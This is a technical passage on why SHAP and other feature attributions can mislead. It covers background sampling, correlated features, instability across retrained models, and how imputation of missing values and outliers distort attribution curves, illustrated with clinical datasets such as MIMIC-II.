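In the earlier risk score, each year of age adds 0.02 and patients average 60 years old. If their ages have a standard deviation of 15, using 100 background rows gives each age attribution a standard error of 0.03. The 45-year-old's attribution of −0.30 is safely negative. A 62-year-old should get +0.04, but about one background sample in eleven will make it negative. A wrong sign for a patient close to the average age is therefore weak evidence of a problem. Because all rows share one background, they also share the same error, so the whole column of age attributions can shift together.

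Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, measured this for a neural network that predicted deaths in intensive care. They drew 100 background datasets of each size and used each one to explain the same 13,476 admissions. Increasing the background from 100 to 1,000 rows reduced the variance of the attributions by a factor of 5 to 23, depending on the variable, compared with the factor of 10 that the formula predicts.

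The order of the variables was still unstable with 1,000 background rows. On a scale where 1 means that neighbouring variables always keep their order, the average score rose only from 0.43 to 0.64. The second quarter of the ranking was the least stable, scoring 0.48 with the larger background. A feature that moves from seventh place to ninth may therefore not need investigating.

A practical way to choose the background size is to increase it until the attributions stop changing. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), a study of a cement substitute made from slag, compared backgrounds of 50, 100, 150 and 200 rows. The last two gave almost the same results, so the researchers used 200.

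A larger background sample won't help if it comes from the wrong population. According to *RelShap* (2026), Laberge and colleagues showed in 2022 that manipulated or heavily skewed background data can substantially distort SHAP explanations. This can also happen unintentionally. Someone who explains predictions for intensive-care patients against a background of outpatients will find large attributions for almost every vital sign. Those attributions will be correct, but only as an unhelpful comparison with outpatients. Even one extreme row can shift the mean of a small background sample.

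Some ways of making attributions more stable also change what they measure. Hwang and colleagues found that replacing the background with a few cluster centres reduced the variation between runs, but the results could differ sharply from those computed with the full training data. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) used background rows similar to the case being explained. This made the attributions less variable on every dataset, though for one variant of SHAP the reduction was only 10.5% and could have been due to chance. A background of similar rows helps explain how a case differs from its neighbours, but it hides any fault the case shares with them, just as an ordinary background hides a fault that affects most of the table.

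The method also samples which subsets of features to reveal. A model with 16 features has 65,536 subsets, and Hwang and colleagues limited Kernel SHAP to 1,024. More computation always reduces this sampling error, which isn't true of the error from an unsuitable background.

### Two features that are copies of each other

Correlated features cause a different problem, which remains even when the attributions are computed exactly. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are identical features with mean zero, such as the same temperature recorded in two columns, and both equal $d$ in the row of interest. The models $2x_1$, $x_1+x_2$ and $11x_1-9x_2$ all predict $2d$ for that row, and they agree on every other real row.

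If the method varies the features independently, the linear formula gives each feature its coefficient times $d$. If the method respects the correlation, knowing one copy reveals the other. The expected prediction is then 0 when neither is known and $2d$ when either or both are known, whichever model produced it. Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(2d-0)+\tfrac12(2d-2d)=d,$$

and the same for $\phi_2$.

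| Model | Varying features independently | Respecting the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| $2x_1$ | $(2d,\ 0)$ | $(d,\ d)$ |
| $x_1+x_2$ | $(d,\ d)$ | $(d,\ d)$ |
| $11x_1-9x_2$ | $(11d,\ -9d)$ | $(d,\ d)$ |

Each column contains an attribution that could lead someone to investigate a problem that doesn't exist. The independent version gives $x_2$ a large negative attribution in the third model, although $x_2$ rises and falls with the prediction. The correlation-respecting version gives $x_2$ half the attribution in the first model, which doesn't use it.

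All three models have the form $x_1+x_2+k(x_1-x_2)$, with $k$ equal to 1, 0 and 10. The last term is zero on every real row, so the data cannot determine $k$, and its value depends on the learning algorithm or the random seed. For example, a penalty on squared coefficients would favour $x_1+x_2$, because its squared coefficients sum to 2, compared with 4 for the first model and 202 for the third.

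The method has to evaluate the model on impossible rows to compute the independent version, where $x_1=d$ and $x_2$ has some other patient's value. With real features, it might combine one patient's systolic blood pressure of 90 with another's diastolic pressure of 100. The training data contained no such patient, so the model's output there may be arbitrary, and the attribution includes that output in its average.

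### The dispute over correlated features

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP to respect correlations between features, but approximated it by varying features independently because that is much easier to compute. Researchers then disagreed about whether the definition or the approximation needed fixing.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warned that assuming independence "may give very wrong explanations", even for a linear model, and extended Kernel SHAP to account for dependence. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, replied that such changes were a mistake and that the independence assumption had been right all along. Their argument is causal. Even if features are correlated in the world, someone can change one input to the model and leave the others alone, and any change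 in the output then depends only on how the function uses that input. Their main example is the first model in the table, with a coefficient of 1 and features that are 0 or 1. The version of SHAP that accounts for dependence gives the copy that the model ignores an attribution of plus or minus a quarter.

The experiments on both sides do little to settle this, because each side measured accuracy against a target that matched its own approach. Aas and colleagues defined the true Shapley values with the correlations included, and found their method closer to those values. Janzing and colleagues compared against $\beta_j(x_j-\mu_j)$, which the independent version computes by definition, and found that version closer.

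Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, then reset each applicant's most important features to the average, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when they used the independent version to choose the features. This is almost guaranteed in a linear model like theirs, because a feature's independent attribution is the amount by which resetting that feature changes the score.

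Their second, more informative example used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. A sparse linear model tends to pick one gene from each correlated group and drop the rest, including some of the 40. Ranking genes by correlation-respecting attributions recovered more of the 40. Fitting a model that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes and explaining it with the independent version also recovered more, and took seconds instead of six hours.

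The independent version is the better place to start when looking for bugs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of these methods, calls it the natural choice for debugging. This version gives zero to any feature the fitted function ignores. It also exposes the hazard in the third model in the table, whose prediction changes from $2d$ to $11d$ or $-9d$ if one of the two temperature columns fails and reads zero. The correlation-respecting version cannot distinguish this model from the harmless ones.

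The correlation-respecting version is useful for finding information that reaches the prediction indirectly. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a mortality model without body mass index, then included that feature when explaining the model. Body mass index received substantial attributions because it correlates with features such as waist circumference. This result can help an investigator check whether a deliberately excluded attribute still matters, but someone looking for a faulty column would waste time on a feature the model never received.

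### Equally accurate models with different rankings

Attributions that differ between retrained models may each describe their model correctly, so the difference is not strictly an artefact of the method. But it can mislead an investigator as an artefact can, by making a chance result of one training run look like a property of the data.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever the model's attribution for $j$ is larger. It is stable if the same ranking applies to every retrained model, and complete if it orders every pair of features without ties. The proof assumes the Rashomon property, which holds if, for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, $j$ has the larger attribution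 after some training run and $k$ has the larger attribution after another.

The proof starts from the fact that a complete ranking must put one of the two features first, say $j$. If the ranking is stable, it also puts $j$ first for the model in which $k$ has the larger attribution, so it is unfaithful to that model. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that this nearly restates the premise. They argue that the premise holds when the features play symmetric roles in the data, something random varies between training runs, and the algorithm has no built-in preference for either feature. Each order then comes up half the time.

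Correlation alone does not make two features swap places in the importance ranking when a model is retrained. In a breast cancer dataset, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped in only 2%. In real loan data, the borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86 but never swapped, because age mattered about three times as much.

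Caraker and colleagues also measured how class imbalance and missing data affect these flip rates. They generated ten features in two correlated groups of five, which gives 20 pairs within groups, and trained 30 models for each condition. They counted a pair as unstable if its flip rate exceeded 10%.

| Condition | Correlation | Unstable pairs (of 20) | Highest flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced classes | 0.8 | 7 | 48.0% |
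| One positive case to three negative | 0.8 | 19 | 51.7% |
| One to five, ten or twenty | 0.8 | 20 | 51.7% |
| No missing values | 0.9 | 12 | not given |
| 5% missing, depending on other features | 0.9 | 17 | 49.7% |
| 5% missing, depending on the missing value itself | 0.9 | 18 | 51.5% |
| 10% missing completely at random | 0.9 | 20 | 51.7% |

The maximum possible is 51.7%, reached when 15 models favour each order. Their explanation is that rare classes and gaps leave less information to determine the model, which seems right, though they did not test it separately. When the classes were balanced, however, 13 of the 20 pairs kept a fairly steady order even at a correlation of 0.8. They also found instability in 68% of 77 public datasets, but they counted a dataset as unstable if it had even one unstable pair.

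Completeness is usually the best requirement to give up. The investigator then reports that two features are tied, or ranks groups of features instead of their members. When the question is why one deployed model made one prediction, it is better to drop stability, because the other models that training might have produced are irrelevant. Stability matters when the investigator wants to show that the training data is at fault, since a fault in the data should affect most of the models trained on it.

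Training several models helps to decide which features to treat as tied. Let $\Delta$ be the average difference between two features' attributions and $\sigma$ its standard deviation across models. If the differences are roughly normal, a single model reverses the average order with probability $\Phi(-\Delta/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a gap half as large as the noise, that is 31%. Averaging $M$ models divides the noise by $\sqrt M$, so reducing the probability to 5% takes

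$$M\ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models, or 11 in this case. If the true gap is zero, no number is enough, and the features should stay tied.

Results on real data can take more models to settle. The order of the two tumour measurements still differed between averages of 25 models 30% of the time. The rate fell to zero with averages of 50, but Caraker and colleagues had trained only 50 models, so those averages were presumably all the same.

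To separate variation caused by the explainer from variation caused by retraining, they also reran Kernel SHAP 20 times on one neural network trained on the breast cancer data, which covers only 569 patients. With 50 background rows, 11% of all feature pairs were unstable, and with 200 rows, 4% were unstable, compared with 87% across 20 retrained networks. Hwang and colleagues also found that retraining changed attributions more than rerunning the explainer did on small datasets, but on datasets of about 45,000 rows, rerunning the explainer generally changed them more. With a large dataset, it therefore makes sense to use computing time for a larger background sample first.

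### When irrelevant features disturb the ranking

Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, studied networks that combine several kinds of molecular measurement. One dataset covered 4,896 proteins and 138 metabolites in 60 samples of human lung cells, some infected with influenza. The researchers added up to 4,000 columns of random noise to the metabolite data, trained ten networks at each noise level and ranked the real features by SHAP.

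Adding more noise made the rankings agree less with those from the original data. Important metabolites tended to drop in rank relative to the proteins, although the metabolites themselves had not changed. In the networks with fixed layer sizes, test performance stayed nearly perfect, so it did not reveal the change in rankings.

Adjusting the layer sizes did not reliably help. When the protein branch of the network started with 128 units per layer, enlarging the metabolite branch and shrinking the protein branch made the rankings steadier but the predictions worse. When that branch started with 512 units per layer, the rankings were steadier if the sizes were left unchanged.

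Random starting weights also affected the rankings. Some molecules that ranked among the most important in one run were below the median in another. Because Claborne and colleagues retrained the network each time, the changes may reflect real differences between networks as well as errors in the attributions. With 60 samples and thousands of features, a network can probably separate infected cells from healthy ones in many ways. Claborne and colleagues recommend checking how much each molecule's rank varies over several training runs, which would show whether a strange feature is important in most runs or ranked high in one by chance.

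### Data where the right attribution is known

None of these comparisons can show whether an attribution is correct, because nobody knows what the model relied on. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, avoided this problem by altering the data so that only one answer was possible.

They took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so the birds no longer predicted the label. They then altered every picture with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring part of it or shifting its colours. A model could now do better than chance only by detecting the alteration. Of the 100 networks they trained, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. Nearly all of the attribution for those 70 should have fallen in the altered region or, in unaltered pictures, where the alteration would have been, since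 its absence identifies a negative.

None of the five heatmap methods consistently placed its attribution in the right region. SHAP did best, averaging 69%, but that region covered 40% of the picture, so random attribution would have scored 40%. SHAP found watermarks well but was much less reliable for other alterations. The methods often found a watermark more easily when it was present than when the network was relying on its absence, so a heatmap may be particularly misleading about a negative prediction.

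Attention weights, which people often read as a measure of importance, can fail to highlight the words a model relies on. Zhou and colleagues took a set of beer reviews with random labels and changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network was over 97% accurate, so it must have been using the articles. But the articles received only 8.6% of its attention weights, slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

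In Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment, heatmaps highlighted a mark that the network did not use, whereas here they missed marks that the network did use. Neither a highlighted region nor a blank one therefore reliably shows what a network used. Before explaining the real model, Zhou and colleagues recommend training one that has to use a known feature and checking whether the chosen method finds it. A method that fails this test on similar data should not be the basis for an investigation.

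### Checks in order

Each check should change only one thing. Writing down the odd attribution precisely beforehand, for example "income has a negative attribution for this applicant", makes it clear whether the change removed it.

Rerunning the explanation five or ten times with different seeds, but the same model, row and background, shows whether an unexpected attribution is stable. If its sign or rank changes, the cause is sampling error, and the remedy is to sample more subsets until the spread is small compared with the attribution. Identical results mean either that the calculation is exact or that the software ignored the seed. Hwang and colleagues found that one of Kernel SHAP's seeds had no effect in their setup.

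Changing the background data can show whether it causes an odd attribution. The first test uses a fresh sample of the same size from the same population. If the oddity disappears, the original sample was too small. The second test uses a deliberately different population, such as patients of the same age. If the oddity appears with only one of the populations, it depends on the comparison, and the attribution may be correct for one that nobody intended. If the oddity remains in both tests, the background is an unlikely cause.

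A second explanation method can help check an odd attribution. The first comparison to make is between the version that treats features as independent and the one that respects their correlations, since a large difference points to correlated features. If other methods also disagree, they may be measuring different things, so disagreement alone doesn't show that one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because methods can share a flaw, as they did with Clark and colleagues' watermark. Some heatmap methods hardly respond to the model's upper layers. A successful dry run is better evidence than a second method that agrees.

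One way to investigate an odd attribution is to train at least five models with different seeds and compare their accuracy and attributions. If equally accurate models lack the oddity, the data do not force it, and searching the training rows for its cause is unlikely to succeed. The original model may still behave badly and need replacing. If nearly every model has the oddity, the data or the features are the most likely causes. Some algorithms produce the same model whatever the seed, as Caraker and colleagues found for boosted trees trained without subsampling, so it may be necessary to retrain on random subsets of the rows.

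**Grouped features.** This check groups strongly correlated features and recomputes the attribution with each group as a single feature, much like an approach that Aas and colleagues propose. In the duplicate example, the group's attribution is $2d$ for all three models under either version. If the group total looks sensible, the odd attributions came from how the method or the model divided the credit. If the total is still strange, the fault probably affects the whole group. The sum has to use signed attributions, because absolute values would give $2d$ for the first two models and $20d$ for the third. Grouping also hides the danger in that third model, so it helps to change one copy alone and see how far the prediction moves.

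## Missing values and imputation as causes of jumps and dips

When an odd curve survives these checks, missing values are a good first place to look for the cause. Most learning algorithms need a number in every cell of the table, so someone has to fill the gaps before training. This step, called imputation, can use a fixed code such as 0 or −1, the column's average, or another model's prediction from the rest of the row. The final model usually can't distinguish filled-in numbers from measurements, so its curve can jump or dip at a value that was filled in many times.

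### Three types of missingness

In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin divided missing values into three types. Blood test results absent from a table of patients are *missing completely at random* if every patient is equally likely to lack one, for example because a lab dropped a few tubes. They are *missing at random* if the chance of a gap depends only on information in the table, as when doctors order the test mainly for older patients and the table includes age. Values are *missing not at random* if the chance also depends on something the table lacks, such as the missing value itself, as when nurses record a heart rate only if it is abnormal.

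These types affect the curves of an explainable boosting machine differently. The model divides each feature's range into bins and gives each bin its own height, so one step of the curve can differ sharply from its neighbours. If every missing blood test is coded as −1, the step at −1 shows how the risk of patients without a result differs from the average, after accounting for the other features.

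If the results are missing completely at random, these patients are a random sample of all patients, so the step should be close to zero. If doctors skip the test for young patients, the age curve accounts for the direct effect of youth, and the step reflects the results that young patients would probably have had. If the results are missing not at random, the step can be far from zero even for patients who match the others on every recorded feature. A non-zero step is therefore evidence that the results aren't missing completely at random, but it can't show whether the recorded features explain why they are missing.

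Chen, Tan and colleagues turned this into a test of whether values are missing completely at random. They divide the height of the step by its standard error and reject that hypothesis if the result differs significantly from zero at the 5% level. They compared it with Little's test, an older method that checks whether rows with different missing columns also have different averages in their other columns. Starting from intensive-care records with complete ages, they deleted ages completely at random in 200 datasets and based on the other features in 200 more.

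| How the ages went missing | Share missing | Little's test rejects | Curve test rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely at random | 10% | 3.5% | 8.0% |
| Completely at random | 20% | 7.0% | 0.5% |
| Completely at random | 30% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Depending on other features | 10% | 100% | 91.0% |
| Depending on other features | 20% | 100% | 88.5% |
| Depending on other features | 30% | 100% | 89.0% |

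A test at the 5% level should reject about 5% of the datasets whose missingness is truly random, and Little's test does. When 20% or 30% of values are missing, the curve test by Chen, Tan and colleagues rejects fewer than that. They conclude that this makes their test more reliable, but it is overcautious and misses about one in ten of the datasets it should reject. It probably misses them because it only detects a difference in risk, which is the difference that matters for debugging a curve, whereas Little's test can detect any difference in the other columns.

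The curve test can also be run separately on values that are missing for different reasons. In US birth records for 2013, the father's education was missing for 10% of births because their areas still used an older certificate that didn't ask for it. Elsewhere, some parents declined to answer, and their infants had a slightly raised risk of death. In the areas with the older certificate, the risk was slightly below the average that might be expected, and the test rejected the hypothesis that the values were missing completely at random, so those areas probably differ from the rest of the country. A single code for both kinds of missing value would have combined the raised risk with the lowered one.

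### Heart rates recorded as zero

In the pneumonia data from the first section, heart rates were missing not at random. Clinicians apparently left out normal rates, and 91% of patients ended up with a value of zero. The curve is lowest at zero, where it is −0.04, and it is +0.22 between 38 and 125, where no patient had a recorded rate.

The difference of 0.26 in log-odds multiplies the odds of death by about 1.3, so a patient with a pulse of 70 would get about 30% higher odds if a nurse recorded the pulse than if she left it blank. Earlier users of the dataset had not noticed the problem.

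Chen, Tan and colleagues repaired the model by editing the curve. They assumed the missing heart rates were spread evenly between 38 and 125, so they lowered that part of the curve to about its level at zero. The result is similar to replacing the missing values with random ones from that range and retraining, but it leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

The edit works because the patients with missing heart rates are at zero, well away from the range that needs correcting. Held-out data from the same source can't confirm the edit, since no test patient has a heart rate in that range either. The flat line also gives a pulse of 120 the same risk as a pulse of 70, which a doctor might want to adjust. Recording the true heart rates would be better, but this is rarely possible afterwards.

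### Oxygen ratios filled with the mean

The second case comes from MIMIC-II, a database of intensive-care patients, and involves the P/F ratio, which measures how well the lungs move oxygen from the air into the blood. In this dataset, low ratios indicate impaired lungs and ratios around 1000 indicate healthy ones. A clinician can roughly check blood oxygen by pinching a fingertip and watching how quickly the colour returns. If it returns quickly, there seems little need to measure the ratio, and 60% of patients had no measurement.

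Whoever prepared the data filled in the missing ratios with 323.6, the mean of the measured ones. In the resulting curve, risk falls as the ratio rises, as expected, except for a sharp dip at about 323. The patients in the dip are mostly healthy people whose ratio nobody measured.

Some invented numbers show who is harmed. Suppose 6,000 patients have a filled-in ratio and a 5% risk of death, while 100 patients have a measured ratio in the same bin and a 20% risk. Ignoring the other features, the model gives them all the same risk:

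$$\frac{6000\times 0.05+100\times 0.20}{6100}\approx 5.2\%.$$

This is nearly right for the 6,000 and almost four times too low for the 100. Average accuracy barely drops, but some seriously ill patients appear to be at low risk.

Fixing this requires giving missing ratios their own code, such as −1, and retraining the model. Editing the curve can't fix it, because both groups are at the same point and so get the same height. Raising the curve there would overstate the risk of the 6,000.

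*On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (2019) helps explain why accuracy doesn't expose such a fault. It proves that filling gaps with the mean can be entirely adequate for prediction, given enough data and a flexible learner. Hardly any real measurement equals the mean exactly, so the mean can act as a code for "missing". With limited data, however, the bin containing the mean has some width, so it also includes patients whose measured values are close to the mean.

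A jump can even be necessary for the best predictions. *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues, 2021) considers gaps filled with the expected value given the row's observed values. Let $f^*$ be the best predictor for complete rows. The best predictor for all rows must agree with $f^*$ on the complete ones. If complete rows can occur everywhere, the only continuous predictor that does so is $f^*$ itself. So if $f^*$ is not the best predictor for the filled-in rows, the best predictor for all rows must be discontinuous. The learning algorithm may therefore be working correctly when it produces a jump, but the jump is still dangerous for patients whose real measurements are near it.

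### Detecting spikes at the mean

Chen, Tan and colleagues automated the search for such dips. Filling missing values with the mean doesn't change a column's mean, so their detector can find the bin containing the imputed values by recomputing the mean of the filled-in column. The same method works for the median.

The detector then has to decide whether that bin is a spike or an ordinary wiggle. For each bin $k$ except those at the ends of a curve, it compares the slope on the right with the slope on the left. With bins of equal width $h$, this second-order difference is proportional to

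$$\frac{f_{k+1}-2f_k+f_{k-1}}{h^2},$$

where $f_k$ is the height of bin $k$. On a straight stretch with heights 0.30, 0.29 and 0.28, the numerator is zero. If the middle bin drops to −0.50, it is 1.58.

The detector pools these values from all the curves and runs an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and scores a point as more unusual the fewer splits it takes to separate it from the rest. A threshold on this score flags about 5% of all bins. If a flagged bin contains the feature's mean, the detector reports a potentially harmful imputation. Because the formula divides by $h^2$, expressing a feature in units ten times larger makes the values computed for it a hundred times larger, so it makes sense to put all features on a common scale first.

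In MIMIC-II, the detector flagged 4 of 13 continuous features and none of those without missing values. If the bins at the mean were no different from any others, a 5% threshold would flag fewer than one of the 13 on average. One of the four was heart rate, which had a small spike that the researchers had not noticed by eye. They did not check whether each flagged spike harmed real patients, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

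The detector would miss the pneumonia case, because the zeros there are far from the mean and the suspicious stretch is a plateau. Listing the most common value in each column and its share of the rows is a simpler check that would find both cases. If 60% of patients have an identical value for a continuous measurement, that value was almost certainly filled in rather than measured.

### Predicting which values are missing

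To investigate why values were missing in MIMIC-II, Chen, Tan and colleagues trained a model for each incomplete feature to predict whether its value was missing, using the other features and the outcome. Seven of the nine models scored above 0.84, where random guessing scores 0.5, and those for sodium and urea scored at least 0.98.

Bilirubin was the most important feature for predicting whether a patient's sodium result was missing. When bilirubin was present, its contribution was −0.4 whatever its value, and when it was missing, the average contribution was +0.93. This suggests that what mattered was whether the bilirubin test had been ordered, not its result. Doctors order blood tests in panels, and the comprehensive panel includes both tests, while the basic one includes sodium but not bilirubin. A patient with a bilirubin result therefore has a sodium result too, but the reverse doesn't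 hold, and the model for predicting missing bilirubin scored only 0.73.

Heart rate and blood pressure showed a similar pattern, probably because a finger sensor can record a pulse without measuring blood pressure. The key feature for urea was body temperature. Urea was more likely to be missing when the temperature was between 36 and 37.5 °C, which suggests that doctors order fewer blood tests for patients with a normal temperature.

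A model can accurately predict which values are missing even when the missingness depends partly on the values themselves, which the table doesn't contain. In simulations with 10% of ages missing according to a linear rule, models predicted whether age was missing with 95.6% accuracy when the rule used only the other features and 95.9% when it also used age. Always guessing "present" would have scored about 90%. An investigator has to ask the people who recorded the data to find out whether a value influenced the decision to record it.

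### Why better imputation can do more harm

Some methods fill in missing values with what seems a better guess than the mean. MissForest predicts each incomplete column from the others with a random forest and repeats this until the imputed values stabilize. Nearest-neighbour imputation averages the measured values of similar patients. But both methods can only learn from patients with a measurement, and in the P/F case those were the patients their doctors worried about.

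When Chen, Tan and colleagues applied these methods to MIMIC-II, the filled-in ratios were well below the true values, which were probably around 1000. This scattered healthy patients among the sick ones and lowered the predicted risk for ratios from 0 to about 800. Filling in the mean causes severe damage, but only in a narrow range, and a visible dip reveals it. With the more advanced methods, each bin contains a smaller share of filled-in values, but the error affects many more patients and leaves a plausible-looking curve. For urea, these methods also added many small spikes.

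Adding a large constant to every filled-in value before training can expose the problem, because the filled-in and measured values then fall in separate ranges. Subtracting the constant afterwards puts both curves on the same plot. The curves should roughly coincide if the filled-in values are accurate and missingness carries no extra information. With MissForest, the curve for filled-in P/F ratios was far below the curve for measured ones.

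### Effects on Shapley values

Missing values make importance rankings less stable, as the previous section described, and imputation can also bias the rankings. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* that a value filled with the mean gets an attribution of zero under the linear formula. If a fraction $p$ of values is missing completely at random and the coefficient stays the same, the feature's mean absolute attribution shrinks to $1-p$ times its original value.

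Vo and colleagues suggest that gaps in the training data can have the opposite effect, because filling them with the mean reduces the feature's variance, which is the denominator of the slope. With a single feature, however, the covariance in the numerator shrinks by the same factor:

$$\beta'=\frac{(1-p)\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)}{(1-p)\,\mathrm{Var}(x)},$$

where the covariance and variance come from the complete rows. The slope is exactly the one those rows would give alone, so any increase is due to chance. With several correlated features, the coefficients can shift systematically, because the others partly stand in for the missing values.

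Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, observed the shrinkage in a tree model that predicted the quality of 1,599 red wines. They deleted 40% of the values at random. Replacing these with the mean made the importance of alcohol, the strongest feature, far too low and raised prediction error from 0.41 to 0.48. With MICE, which works like MissForest but usually uses linear models, the error was 0.42.

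Low prediction error doesn't guarantee accurate attributions. Vo and colleagues deleted 40% of the values in a Californian housing dataset and fitted linear regressions to the imputed data. Mean imputation gave a lower prediction error than MICE (0.250 against 0.271), but its Shapley values were further from those of the complete data (an error of 0.129 against 0.082). They also warn against relying on the built-in handling of missing values in XGBoost, a tree-based method, but they base this warning on a comparison between XGBoost and a linear regression. In the housing data, the discrepancy was about the same with 20% of values missing as with 80%, so most of it probably comes from the difference between the models.

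In *The impact of imputation quality on machine learning classifiers*, Shadbahr, Roberts and colleagues (2023) simulated 25 equally important features whose Shapley values should be distributed symmetrically. In a random forest, the distributions were less skewed after MICE imputation than after mean imputation for 21 of the 25 features. In XGBoost, they were less skewed after MICE than after a neural-network method for only 15 features, which could easily be chance. The choice of imputation method had little effect on classification performance.

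Sometimes whole columns are missing because a hospital never records them. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that imputing such columns before computing Shapley values produced a mean squared error up to 3.1 times that of methods without imputation. In the paper's clinical data, imputation could be worse than using only the one site with complete records.

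Multiple imputation helps to show whether an odd attribution depends on the filled-in values. It creates $m$ copies of the table with different plausible guesses, then fits and explains a model for each. The total variance of an averaged attribution is

$$T=\bar W+\Bigl(1+\frac1m\Bigr)B,$$

where $\bar W$ is the average variance within a copy and $B$ is the variance between copies. A single imputation leaves out $B$, and Golchian and Wright found that it usually made explanations look too certain. If $B$ is large compared with $\bar W$, the guesses account for much of the uncertainty. A small $B$ is only reassuring if the imputation method is sound, since every copy can share the same bias.

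Another check is to refit the model with a different way of handling missing values. *ITU-DESC* (2026), a dementia risk score with 38 features, originally filled each gap with a random value unrelated to the participant, which removes any information in the pattern of gaps. When the researchers let the learning algorithm handle the gaps directly, the same six features stayed at the top. Length of mobile phone use fell from 25th to 34th, so the researchers based their interpretation mainly on features that ranked highly both times.

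Ordinary imputation doesn't reliably remove information about missingness. *Identifying the severity of diabetic retinopathy by visual function measures* reports that models still picked up differences between patient groups in how often a value was missing, even after a well-established imputation procedure.

### Additive models that represent missingness

An alternative is to show the effect of a missing value explicitly. *Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values* (McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues, 2024) introduces M-GAM, which adds a separate term to each feature's curve for every reason a value can be missing. One credit dataset, for example, has different codes for a report that nobody found and a report with no usable information. M-GAM can also adjust the curves of other features when a value is missing, such as by giving more weight to breathing rate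 when a patient has no P/F ratio.

McTavish and colleagues prove that even perfect imputation can lose information. In their construction, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are coin flips, and the outcome $Y$ equals $X_1X_2$ except for a random error with probability $k_1$. Whether $X_1$ is missing also matches $Y$, except for an error with a smaller probability, $k_2$. With $k_1=0.2$ and $k_2=0.1$, a model given only the true values of $X_1$ and $X_2$ is at most 80% accurate, while a model given only whether $X_1$ is missing can be 90% accurate. A real example would be a test that doctors skip for people who are unlikely to have the disease.

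All these terms could make the model unreadable. With 23 features and one reason for missingness, the original features, gap indicators and adjustments add up to 552 inputs, even before any features are binned. M-GAM therefore penalises every non-zero coefficient. On the credit data, a model with 20 coefficients was more accurate than several models with far more, and on four real datasets no alternative was substantially better. However, the model depends on recording habits, which can change when a hospital adopts a new form or orders tests more freely.

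### Whether smoother models avoid the defect

A smooth curve can't have a narrow dip, so a smoother model can hide the defect caused by filled-in values and spread the harm to more patients. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, fitted several kinds of additive model to MIMIC-II, where they give the filled-in mean P/F ratio as 332. The tree-based curve dropped sharply at that value. The spline has to bend gradually, so it was distorted from about 300 to 600 and underestimated the risk throughout that range. Its accuracy score was 82.8%, against 83.4% for the tree-based model, so accuracy gave little indication of the defect.

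Smoothness helps with the small spikes that advanced imputation adds to a curve like the one for urea, because those spikes are mostly noise. But a low-risk group that makes up 60% of the data will affect any model that gives it the same value as sick patients.

Tree-based curves can also have dips unrelated to missing data. For systolic blood pressure, Chang and colleagues found dips near 175, 200 and 225, and suggest that doctors treat patients more aggressively above these thresholds, much as intensive treatment makes asthma look protective in the pneumonia data. But when they generated outcomes from a smooth curve, the tree-based models still learned a drop at 175 and a jump at 225, so at least part of the pattern may come from the learning algorithm. An investigator should count how many rows in a dip have filled-in values before blaming imputation.

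## Outliers and wrong labels

Imputation puts a doubtful value into many rows. A typing error may be in only one row, but depending on that row's role, it can change the explanations of all the others.

When the row an analyst is explaining is an outlier, its attribution is large because its value is far from the mean, and correcting the value changes only that explanation. An outlier in the training data can distort the fitted model, which changes every row's explanation. An outlier in the background data moves the reference point, which also changes every explanation but not the predictions. Since the background is usually a sample of the training table, one bad row can have all three effects.

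### One typing error in nine rows

Suppose eight rows have $x=1$ to $8$ and $y=2x$. The ninth should have $x=9$ and $y=18$, but someone typed $x=90$. A least-squares line through the correct data has a slope of 2, and $x$ averages 5. With the error, the mean is 14 and the slope is

$$\beta=\frac{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2}=\frac{768}{6540}\approx0.117.$$

The table applies the linear formula, $\beta(x-\mu)$, to the row at $x=8$, which is itself correct.

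| Model | Background | Calculation | Attribution at $x=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | $2\times(8-5)$ | +6 |
| Faulty | Faulty | $0.117\times(8-14)$ | −0.70 |
| Faulty | Clean | $0.117\times(8-5)$ | +0.35 |
| Clean | Faulty | $2\times(8-14)$ | −12 |

The faulty background reverses the attribution's sign, and the distorted model shrinks its magnitude. Correcting only the background restores the sign but leaves the attribution 17 times too small. Correcting only the model moves the attribution from −0.70 to −12, further from the correct value, so someone who made only that repair might conclude that the typing error was not the cause.

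The faulty row's attribution is $0.117\times(90-14)=+8.9$, close to the correct value of +8. The other eight attributions all lie between −1.5 and −0.7, so a search for unusual attributions would still find the row.

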